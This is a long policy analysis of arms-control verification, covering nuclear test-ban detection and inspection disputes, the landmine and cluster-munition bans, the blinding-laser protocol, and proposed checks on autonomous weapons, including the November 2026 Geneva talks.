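The American number had already fallen a long way. The United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960, and the Soviet Union countered with three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The United States maintained that the number must follow from "scientific fact", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*.

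The Soviet offer of 1962 rested partly on a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side thought Washington would accept two to four inspections, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that December to accept what he thought was Dean's offer. By the following July, Khrushchev had ruled out even one inspection. Kimball and Boese (2003) report in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* that he compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon.

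Seismology could not settle how many inspections were needed. A formerly secret history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968) gives a 1965 estimate that a proposed seismic system would leave about nine events a year above magnitude 4.5 unidentified. If one of the nine was a secret test, three inspections of randomly chosen events would have a 33% chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 78% chance. If three of the nine were tests, three inspections would have a 76% chance of reaching at least one, and seven would be certain to. The right number of inspections therefore depends on whether a government fears a single hidden test or a series.

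In 1965 the agency argued that any test the United States missed would normally be small and unlikely to affect the strategic balance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the Soviet Union could learn something important from small tests. They also doubted that a few inspections would help, because the United States would not ask to inspect the site of a test it had not detected.

### How much doubt is acceptable

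The political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, concluded that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want a treaty and think workable checks will not cost too much. Players who do not want a treaty exploit the real difficulties of checking to block it. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later test talks, similarly argues that opponents of a ban presented uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw.

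The history supports Gallagher well. By 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought that better techniques allowed three inspections to detect as much as seven would have in 1963. On that estimate the old gap had disappeared, yet the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer and a complete ban was still three decades away. The Reagan administration later announced that even a verifiable complete ban was not a priority. Some objections were far-fetched. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled a military argument that the Soviet Union might test behind the moon.

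Detection technology still limited what politicians could agree on. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests only where each side trusted its own instruments to detect them, which meant in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Allowing underground tests also suited the American military, because Kennedy had won its support by promising a vigorous programme of them.

In the 1980s the American negotiator Paul Nitze called verification "effective" if a country could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively" (quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*). Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should detect patterns of marginal violations. Under Nitze's standard, some tests can go undetected if they are too small to matter militarily. Daley expects a similar argument over the smallest undeclared AI training run that a treaty's monitors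 must be able to detect.

### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids nuclear explosions everywhere, including underground. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors. Government scientists had spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind the network, mostly before negotiations on the treaty began.

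When seismic stations record a tremor, analysts first work out where and how deep it was. This rules out an explosion for many earthquakes, which start deeper than anyone can drill or under the sea far from any drilling ship. For the rest, analysts look at the shape of the signal. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first wave to arrive is a push at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. An earthquake also puts more of its energy than an explosion does into slower waves that shake the ground sideways or travel along the surface. A strong first wave followed by weak slow ones therefore suggests an explosion.

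The slow waves from small events fade before they reach distant stations, so analysts need stations within about 1,600 kilometres, which pick up higher frequencies. In August 1997 American officials suspected a Russian test after a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near the Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and the suspicion subsided.

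The other sensors cover places where seismic stations work poorly, and one type can prove that an explosion was nuclear. The detection figures in the table come from the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a review for the American government.

| Sensor | Stations planned | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Locates underground explosions and helps separate them from earthquakes |
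| Underwater sound | 11 | Detects explosions equal to 10 tonnes of TNT or less anywhere in the oceans |
| Very low-pitched sound in air | 60 | Detects explosions in the atmosphere and helps to locate others |
| Radioactive particles and gases | 80 | Can show that an explosion was nuclear |

Radioactive gas may take days or weeks to reach a station, and sometimes none escapes. The council estimated that xenon gas might be detectable off-site in at least half of tests of about a kiloton or more. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

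The United States also has its own sensors, which the council considered better than the international network, but most of their data are secret. The network's data are available to every member, so governments can argue about the same recordings. Washington had no such shared evidence when it accused Russia over the 9M729 missile.

### From magnitude to yield

For small explosions in hard, stable rock, the council used this relation between seismic magnitude, m, and explosive yield in kilotons, Y:

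m = 4.45 + log₁₀ Y

The logarithm of 1 is zero, so one kiloton gives a magnitude of 4.45. The logarithm of 0.1 is −1, so a tenth of a kiloton gives 3.45. Each step of one on the magnitude scale is a tenfold change in yield.

The constant varies with the rock. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) puts it at 4.55 for the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, which fits the yields Russia later announced. The council used 4.05 for places where the ground absorbs more of the signal. A reading of 3.45 there could mean a quarter of a kiloton instead of a tenth, so analysts need to know the local geology to estimate a yield.

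The council calculated that the network's main seismic stations alone, as they stood in 2007, had a 90% chance of detecting an ordinary underground test of about 0.09 kilotons in much of Asia, Europe and North Africa. For the world as a whole, the figure was about 0.2 kilotons. Both yields are far smaller than that of the Hiroshima bomb.

A state can also muffle an explosion so that it sends a weaker signal through the ground. Governments have tried this so rarely that nobody, including a government planning to cheat, can predict the effect with confidence. A 2002 American review concluded that a state could not confidently hide a test larger than one or two kilotons. The 2012 review found that, even with the best muffling, a tester across most of the northern continents would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection to 10%. At well-monitored locations the limit was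 at most a few hundred tonnes.

The risk of getting caught at least once grows with each test. A state with a 90% chance of hiding each test has a 73% chance of hiding all of three tests and a 35% chance of hiding all of ten. In the earlier arithmetic, a 10% chance of getting caught deters a state only if the penalty is at least nine times the gain. For three tests, the penalty needs to be only 2.7 times the gain, though the gain should also be larger because the state should learn more from three tests than from one.

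### What a hidden test would be worth

Experienced nuclear powers are best able to hide a test, but they already have working weapons. The National Research Council thought that Russia and China could use small tests to check parts of their computer models and modernise their arsenals. The two countries would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton to field new strategic weapons outside the range of designs they had already tested, and the network and American sensors would be likely to detect those tests.

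A new nuclear power with enough fissile material can build a simple bomb without testing, so a test ban cannot stop it from getting one. Small tests might help it develop a crude weapon that threatened its neighbours, but it would find them expensive and hard to conceal. It could not rely on a hydrogen bomb without larger tests.

The council could not identify any gain from hidden tests that would force the United States to resume testing. On this view the test ban meets Nitze's standard, because the tests most likely to escape detection would gain a violator little. That judgement is weakest for China, which has carried out about 45 known tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. In 2012 the council said it was unclear how China would use very small tests. China has since built up its arsenal quickly. With so little test data and new warheads to design, it may have more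 to learn from small explosions than the United States or Russia.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century.

| Test | Magnitude measured by the network | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | Detected in Canada about two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | None found |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | Detected in Japan 55 days later |
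| January 2016 | 4.8 | None firmly linked to the test |
| September 2016 | 5.1 | None firmly linked to the test |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | None firmly linked to the test |

The seismic stations detected all six North Korean tests, although the network was far from complete in 2006. The council's relation between seismic magnitude and yield gives about 0.45 kilotons for the first test, which agrees with the American estimate of less than one kiloton. The radioactive evidence was much less consistent. In 2009 analysts could tell that the event was an explosion at the expected location, and North Korea announced that it was nuclear, but no radioactive gas was detected to confirm this.

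North Korea wanted the world to know about these tests, so they are a poor guide to how well the network would detect a test that a government tried to hide. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions within days of the first test, but North Korea, which has never signed the test-ban treaty, carried out five more.

### A treaty that is not in force

The treaty takes effect only after ratification by 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors when the talks ended. The rule ensures that no country with nuclear technology has to give up testing while another stays free to test, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Kommersant reported in September 2026 that a 179th country had recently ratified the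 treaty, which was still not in force.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that other countries could cheat and that the United States might need tests to keep its warheads reliable. A 2012 National Research Council review found that the United States could maintain its weapons without test explosions if it funded the necessary science.

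The sensors operate anyway, under provisional arrangements, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. A member's request would then need approval from at least 30 states on a 51-state council. Inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for escaping gas, disturbed ground and other traces. The National Research Council thought they would probably find evidence of a test above about 0.1 kilotons if they knew fairly precisely where to look and the host did not obstruct them. For now the organisation can only practise inspections, and about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia in November 2026, according to Kommersant.

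### What counts as zero

The treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. Weapons laboratories can legally blow up plutonium with ordinary explosives as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction starts. The dispute is over experiments that do start one but release only a tiny amount of nuclear energy, often less than the ordinary explosive releases.

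The United States says that all the main nuclear powers agreed during the talks to ban any nuclear yield, and in 2011 the State Department published a collection of their statements as evidence. But the United States and Russia had long used different definitions of "hydronuclear" experiments, which have very small yields. American laboratories set the upper limit at the equivalent of 2 kilograms of TNT, while Russian laboratories set it at 100 kilograms. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, left experiments below a tonne out of his catalogue of Soviet nuclear tests. President Eisenhower likewise decided that the 46 hydronuclear experiments American laboratories carried out during the testing moratorium of 1958–61 were not weapon tests.

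No distant sensor can detect a nuclear explosion with a yield of a few kilograms inside a steel vessel. Even monitors at the test site might struggle to tell it from a lawful experiment, though the National Research Council suggested that agreements between countries to open their test sites to one another could reduce suspicion. The council saw no significant advantage in testing below a tonne. A ban on tests of any yield is simple to state but impossible to verify at the lowest yields. A ban only on tests above some small yield would be easier to verify, but it would legalise tests that are now forbidden.

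### The accusations since 2023

In November 2023 President Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, saying this put Russia in the same position as the United States, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would not test unless the United States did.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not say whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests did not involve nuclear explosions. Trump, however, accused Russia and China of secretly testing underground. Putin then told his officials to draw up proposals on preparing for tests. Russia and China both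 deny Trump's accusation (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

The charge against Russia dates from 2019, when the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. The United States has published no measurements to support this, and if the explosions were as small as it suspects, seismic stations would have recorded nothing.

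The United States has been more specific about China. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tonnes. He said China had muffled its explosions to hide them. A colleague, Christopher Yeaw, later said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at China's Lop Nur test site on the day of the alleged test. China called the accusation unfounded.

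Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, replied that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test. The Kazakh station had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but the organisation could not determine their cause from those data. It says the network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, a more cautious estimate than the National Research Council's.

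The council's relation equates a magnitude of 2.75 with a yield of about 20 tonnes. An explosion of several hundred tonnes could produce a signal this weak only if China had muffled it very effectively. The reading therefore fits the American account, but it would also fit a small earthquake or an ordinary explosion. If Washington has better evidence, it has not published it. American scientists are still working on how to recognise muffled tests, and *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives meant to help them.

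Resuming tests to punish China would make little sense. The United States already has the most test data, so China would learn more from a new round of full-sized explosions. The National Research Council warned that a general return to such tests would probably create new threats to the United States.

Inspectors might have settled the question if they had reached Lop Nur in the summer of 2020, because the radioactive gases they look for decay within weeks or months. The United States made its detailed accusation more than five years after the event. By then, even with a treaty in force, inspectors would have had to drill for debris at a site they could locate only roughly.

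## Landmines and autonomous weapons: bans that rely on stigma

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 has no inspectorate or sensor network. Members report on their own compliance, and a government could probably hide a few thousand mines in a warehouse. Yet members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and none left the treaty until 2025. Landmines are therefore a good case for examining whether stigma can make a weapons ban hold without strong verification.

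### How disgrace can restrain a government

Disgrace can work from outside or inside a government. Punishment by foreign governments and voters adds to the penalty L in the earlier arithmetic and depends on detection. But if officials themselves find the weapon repugnant, engineers may resign or talk to journalists, and ministers may never ask for the option. The government bears this internal cost, D, even if no outsider finds out. Cheating now brings (1 − p)G − pL − D, so the chance of detection needed to deter it is

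p ≥ (G − D)/(G + L)

If G and L are both 10, a D of 6 cuts the required chance of detection from 50% to 20%. If D is as large as G, the ban needs no monitoring. But if a threat of war raises G to 30 while L and D stay the same, the required chance rises to 60%.

Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* explains how such a stigma might arise. Price argued that the cruelty of gas does not explain its disgrace, since shells and bullets also kill horribly. Diplomats at The Hague had singled out gas before any army used it on a large scale, so later critics could appeal to an existing distinction between gas and other weapons. Over time, governments came to see refraining from gas as part of being a civilised state. On this view, a government may keep the rule to preserve its image of itself as civilised, without calculating the chance of getting caught.

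Nina Tannenwald made a similar argument in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She chose cases in which fear of retaliation seemed too weak to explain restraint. The United States did not use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or Iraq, which had none, or in Korea, when the Soviet arsenal was still small. Some of her best evidence comes from officials who resented the restraint. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, which suggests that they saw it as an obstacle.

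Other explanations fit part of this history. American planners wanted to save a limited stockpile for a war in Europe, found few suitable targets in Korea, and worried that China or the Soviet Union would widen the war. The public's aversion may also be weaker than Tannenwald thought. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, but about half did when it was twice as likely to work. For many respondents, D was real but smaller than a large military gain.

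### How campaigners made landmines disreputable

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or trips a wire, whether that person is a soldier or a child. It may stay dangerous for decades after the war. Armies nevertheless treated mines as ordinary equipment, and more than 50 countries made them.

Price's 1998 article *Reversing the Gun Sights* describes how a network of private organisations changed this. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines publicised the injuries and connected them to rules that governments already accepted, especially the rule against indiscriminate attacks. It also shifted the burden of proof to armies, which had to explain why they needed mines. A 1996 study published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), with the help of serving and retired officers, found little evidence that antipersonnel mines had ever decided a conflict. The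 campaign therefore lowered G as well as raising D.

In 1996 governments failed to agree on a ban on antipersonnel landmines within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty whose members decide by consensus. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. China, India, Russia and the United States did not join.

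The American record is probably the best evidence that stigma can restrain a country. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, but it stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and, apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan, did not use them after the 1991 Gulf War. However, it usually fought abroad with control of the air, so it needed mines less than a small country expecting an invasion would.

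### What the treaty forbids, and who checks

Members promise never, under any circumstances, to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years, with possible extensions, to clear mined land. They may keep the minimum number needed for training. The treaty permits mines meant for vehicles and those that a soldier sets off by remote control, because a person then decides when each one explodes.

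Each member reports every year on its stocks, minefields and progress. No international official checks on site whether these reports are correct or complete. *Landmine Monitor*, an annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, partly fills this gap. Its researchers compare official statements with news reports, photographs and casualty records. They can't enter military depots, but they can publicly embarrass a government, which matters because the treaty relies on stigma.

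The landmine treaty allows investigations. A member that suspects another can request clarification through the UN Secretary-General. If the answer does not satisfy it, the members can vote by majority to send up to nine experts, who may stay for 14 days and spend up to seven at any one site. Members never sent a mission in the treaty's first 25 years. A small hidden stock of landmines, unlike one of nuclear weapons, would not let one country dominate another, so members could leave this power unused without much risk.

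A dispute between Thailand and Cambodia, both members, shows when that power would be useful. On 16 July 2025 three Thai soldiers on patrol near the border stepped on a mine. Thailand said that Cambodian troops had recently laid it, while Cambodia said the mines in the area were old. A week later a Thai soldier lost a leg to another mine, and four days of fighting followed. Thailand asked for clarification on 24 July, and Cambodia replied in October, according to Landmine Monitor (2025). A British expert who studied photographs of the mines thought they had been buried for a few months at most. Inspectors with access to the site could have tested that judgement, though they might not have been able to establish who laid the mines.

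### What the treaty achieved

The table combines figures from Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) with clearance totals from *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) by MAG, a British mine-clearance charity.

| | Progress | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | 94 members have destroyed over 55 million mines | Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines in 2008 and 2010 and still hold stocks |
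| Production | 12 states remained on the list of producers in 2025, and only four of them appeared to be active | The list does not include members that were then planning to leave and resume production |
| Trade | Open exports have been rare since the 1990s | The United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and Iran has advertised them |
| Use | Few governments still lay mines | Russia and Myanmar use them extensively, and Iran, North Korea and Ukraine have also used them |
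| Clearance | Teams cleared 163 square kilometres in 2025 and destroyed 115,000 mines | At least 57 countries and other areas were contaminated in the 2025 count |

Stockpile destruction is the strongest evidence that the ban had an effect. Signing a treaty takes little effort, but destroying mines costs money and leaves a state unable to use them at short notice. Most of these governments did not expect an invasion, however, so the figure does not show that they gave up a weapon they urgently needed.

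Casualties are a poorer measure of compliance. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured about 25 people a day in 1999 and fewer than ten a day in 2013. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that they killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, or about 19 a day. Half of those casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty. The number rose in Syria because people were returning home after the war, often to land mined years earlier. Improvised mines also cause much of the harm, and many of them are laid by armed groups that cannot join the treaty.

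Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that new use, production and acquisition contributed to the 2025 total. New use clearly did, but the European governments that want to resume production could have contributed little or nothing, because the first of their withdrawals took effect four days before the year ended.

### Five neighbours of Russia leave

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed two weeks later. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for a changing situation.

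| State | Joined | Exit took effect | Earlier view of its armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 December 2025 | December 2024: no current need to leave |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 December 2025 | January 2024: against leaving |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 December 2025 | None reported |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 January 2026 | 2022: mines not a "critical and necessary capability" |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 February 2026 | None reported |

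The military assessments that Landmine Monitor collected make these exits puzzling. Latvia's commander had said that other weapons could do the same job better, that mines did little against armoured infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would tie up many soldiers. A year later, little about mines had changed, but Donald Trump had returned to the White House and European governments were less sure of American protection. The governments that left may also have wanted to show Russia, and their own voters, that they were preparing for war.

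The withdrawals weaken the case for relying on stigma, whether or not mines would add much to these countries' defence. If they would, the ban held only while the countries felt safe; if not, stigma failed to outweigh even a modest gain. The governments also faced few consequences for leaving. The UN Secretary-General, the African members and at least 22 individual members expressed concern, but no government imposed sanctions, and Landmine Monitor called the overall reaction "relatively muted".

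Poland and Finland now plan to make millions of mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026). Each had destroyed about a million under the treaty, so they have to rebuild stocks they once had in storage. The ban thus gave Russia some warning of their change of policy, though it could not prevent the change.

The treaty still has 162 members. Norway has stayed even though it also borders Russia, which suggests that geography alone did not decide which countries left. Lebanon recently joined after years of conflict with Israel, which is not a member.

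### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A member can withdraw from the treaty with six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice period ends, the withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop governments from giving up the ban when they would be most tempted to use mines.

In July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty instead. Its draft law relied on a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that sometimes releases a state from a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". The argument is that when Ukraine signed the mine ban, it was counting on a 1994 promise by Russia, Britain and the United States not to use force against it.

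Landmine Monitor replies that the mine ban applies "under any circumstances", allows no reservations, and was written to apply in war. These are strong arguments, because a treaty that restricts withdrawal in wartime would make little sense if members could suspend it at will. Landmine Monitor also claims that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument during armed conflict. This claim is weaker, because Article 73 says only that the convention does not prejudge how hostilities affect treaties.

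Ukraine was also breaking the treaty before it announced the suspension. It had kept old stocks past its deadline and accepted American mines, and there are growing signs that its troops have laid some. It is still investigating reports that its forces fired mines by rocket in and around Izium in 2022, when Russian troops occupied the city. Most of this evidence was public, but other members did little about it. They sympathised with Ukraine, and few wanted to shame a country under attack by an army that has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine against it.

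### Lithuania and cluster munitions

Lithuania had already left a similar treaty, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Bombs that fail to explode endanger civilians much as mines do. Like the mine ban, the convention relies on members' own reports, and by the end of 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared.

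In July 2024 Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, although the country had never owned the weapons. The withdrawal took effect in March 2025, making Lithuania the first country to leave. The government cited Russia's use of cluster munitions in Ukraine and said it needed every effective means of defence. Its defence minister argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not announce which weapons it would do without. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland had never joined, so Lithuania had accepted a restriction that its closest military partners had not.

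The four defence ministers recommended leaving the mine treaty 12 days after this exit took effect. The first exit may have made later ones less embarrassing, but all the governments were also responding to the same war. MAG (2026) reports that cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, up from a little over 300 the year before, and that 87% of the casualties were civilians.

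### Would inspectors have kept them in?

The departing governments cited Russia, which had never joined the mine ban or the cluster munitions treaty and openly had both weapons. None said it was leaving because another member had cheated, so inspections showing that Estonia and Finland had no hidden mines would not have addressed their concern. By contrast, the INF Treaty ended after the United States accused a fellow member of violating it.

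Better verification might have helped indirectly if Russia had refused to join only because it doubted that others would comply, but there is little sign of that. Russia has a long land border and a large army that routinely uses mines, and in 2024 it was the only country to vote against the General Assembly's resolution supporting the ban.

These treaties also did not depend on reciprocity, which restrained the use of gas in wartime. Members gave up mines whether or not their enemies did, because the aim was to protect civilians, and an army's mines endanger its own civilians even if the enemy lays mines too. This reasoning allowed states to conclude a treaty without the great powers. It also meant that members beside a hostile non-member gained nothing militarily by keeping the ban.

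### Blinding lasers and Scharre's comparison

Campaigners most often cite blinding lasers as an example of banning a weapon before armies depend on it. In the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes, and China was offering one for export. In 1995 the members of the CCW added a protocol against laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The protocol forbids using or transferring them but not building them, and provides for no inspections. The United States cancelled one of its programmes that year, and no army is known to have fielded such weapons on a large scale since.

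Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compared the landmine ban with many others in *Army of None* (2018). He found that a ban's success depends mostly on how horrible people think the weapon is, how useful armies think it is, and how many countries have to cooperate. Bans tend to succeed when a weapon seems horrible and only slightly useful, but revulsion is rarely enough if the weapon offers a decisive advantage. He also found that clear rules work better than complicated ones, because governments can tell when someone has broken a clear rule.

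| Rule | Military value | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1868: no exploding bullets under 400 grams | Low against people, higher against aircraft | Armies later used them against aircraft but did not adopt them generally against soldiers |
| 1936: submarines must see to the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it | High, because surfacing exposed the submarine | Germany, Britain and the United States all broke the rule in the Second World War |
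| 1995: no lasers designed to blind | Low, because other weapons disable soldiers as well | The ban has held |
| 1997: no antipersonnel mines | Low for most members, disputed for those facing Russia | Most members comply, but five have left |

The pattern suggests that military value matters more than inspection, since none of these rules had inspectors. The laser ban may have held because armies lost little by accepting it, which is the objection Downs and his colleagues raised about compliance in general. Armies could still use lasers to aim, measure distance and temporarily dazzle people, which was most of what they wanted.

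A weakness of Scharre's method is that nobody measures how useful a weapon seems before learning whether the ban succeeded. If armies obey a rule, observers can easily conclude that the armies never wanted the weapon. The contradictory Baltic assessments show how quickly official opinions can change. Still, the submarine case is hard to explain without appealing to the weapon's usefulness, because the rule was clear, attacks on civilian crews were widely condemned, and the largest navies broke the rule anyway.

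### A weapon whose trigger is software

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon chooses and attacks its targets without further human action. A landmine does this crudely, by responding to weight or a tripwire, while some modern systems use radar or cameras. Since the 1980s, ships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and the Israeli Harpy drone searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Campaigners worry most about weapons that would hunt people.

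The Russian MOB, a mine that sprays fragments in one direction, shows why a ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to check. The Mine Ban Treaty lets soldiers set it off by remote control but forbids fitting the same mine with a fuze that responds to a victim. A deminer who finds one can at least examine the fuze, but in a drone the equivalent difference may be a few lines of code.

An autonomous attack drone needs the same camera, radio, processor and explosives that a remotely piloted one carries. Many piloted drones already have image-recognition software that keeps them on the operator's chosen target after enemy jamming cuts the radio link. An observer who watches a drone hit a truck cannot tell whether a person picked that truck, approved a suggestion from the software, or did nothing after launch. Intercepting the radio signal would not show who chose the target, since an operator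 may be watching the video without making any decisions.

Inspectors would learn more by reading the software, but they would also learn how the drone recognises targets and what would fool it. This makes the transparency–security trade-off severe, and Vaynman and Volpe placed recent drones in their dead zone. The owner could also load different software the day after the inspectors left. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a ban cannot hold, even with perfect monitoring, if a state can acquire the weapon quickly enough. Changing the code in a fleet of drones could take hours, whereas Russia needed years to develop and test the 9M729 missile. This comparison assumes the state already has working autonomous software. Developing it takes longer, but a state could do much of that work lawfully, for example on weapons that attack only other drones.

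Nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements, such as neutron counts, that experts on both sides accepted. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can study the inner workings of a model, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that governments may need to begin with voluntary openness about their military AI, because it is probably too early for agreed limits. The paper relies mainly on nuclear precedents, however. The laser ban has lasted without any measurements, so the lack of them makes a ban fail only if armies badly want the weapon.

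### Proposed checks

| Check | What it could show | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed logs of each attack | Who approved the strike, when, and what the operator could see | Switch off the logging, withhold the records or let operators approve targets without looking |
| Records of tests and legal reviews | What the weapon was designed to do and how often it failed | Omit tests, or change the software afterwards |
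| A ban on targeting people | Whether repeated attacks hit people away from military equipment | Claim that a human chose the targets |
| Limits on area and duration | Whether weapons strike outside a declared zone or long after launch | Hide the launch time, or blame a malfunction |

In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapons log the data and the human command behind each attack. The state would lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Investigators could later ask for the record of a suspicious strike without seeing all the others. The state would have to cooperate, and the check would come after the attack. A genuine record may also prove little about human judgement, since an operator who approves ten targets a minute has an average of six seconds for each.

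The other approach is to regulate what outsiders can see. In 2021 the ICRC recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limiting the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale. In 2022 Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested restricting a system's physical features or observable behaviour, because inspectors cannot easily verify what its software can do. A rule that autonomous weapons may attack only warships in the open sea would be fairly easy to monitor, but a rule for a crowded city would be harder, because tanks, cars and people are close together and one wrong hit could be an accident.

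By Scharre's criteria, the prospects for a complete ban on autonomous weapons are poor. Jamming in Ukraine has given armies a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, and dozens of countries can build drones. A ban on only those weapons that target people looks more promising. It resembles the landmine ban, and Scharre thought armies might give up less by accepting it, since they most need machine speed against missiles and other machines. But infantry do much of the fighting in Ukraine, and an army short of soldiers may disagree that it would be giving up less.

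### The Geneva negotiations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. From 2024, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Start negotiating a binding protocol |
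| United States | Voluntary norms instead of immediate treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Existing laws of war are enough, and talks must respect states' defence interests |
| China | Has supported a ban on weapons that no human could stop, a definition that covers few real systems |
| ICRC | Binding rules that preserve meaningful human control |
| Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups | A binding treaty, with a ban on systems that target people |

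The seven countries brought their proposal to the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision, and the conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. It told the experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and again put off deciding whether that instrument would be binding.

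This lets the experts work on a full text instead of a list of elements, which is a modest step forward, though the Swiss president of the conference called it significant. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that campaigners blamed mainly Russia, but also the United States. The campaigners say drones able to choose their own targets have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet in large numbers. The delay therefore matters, because the laser ban came before armies had built their plans around the weapon.

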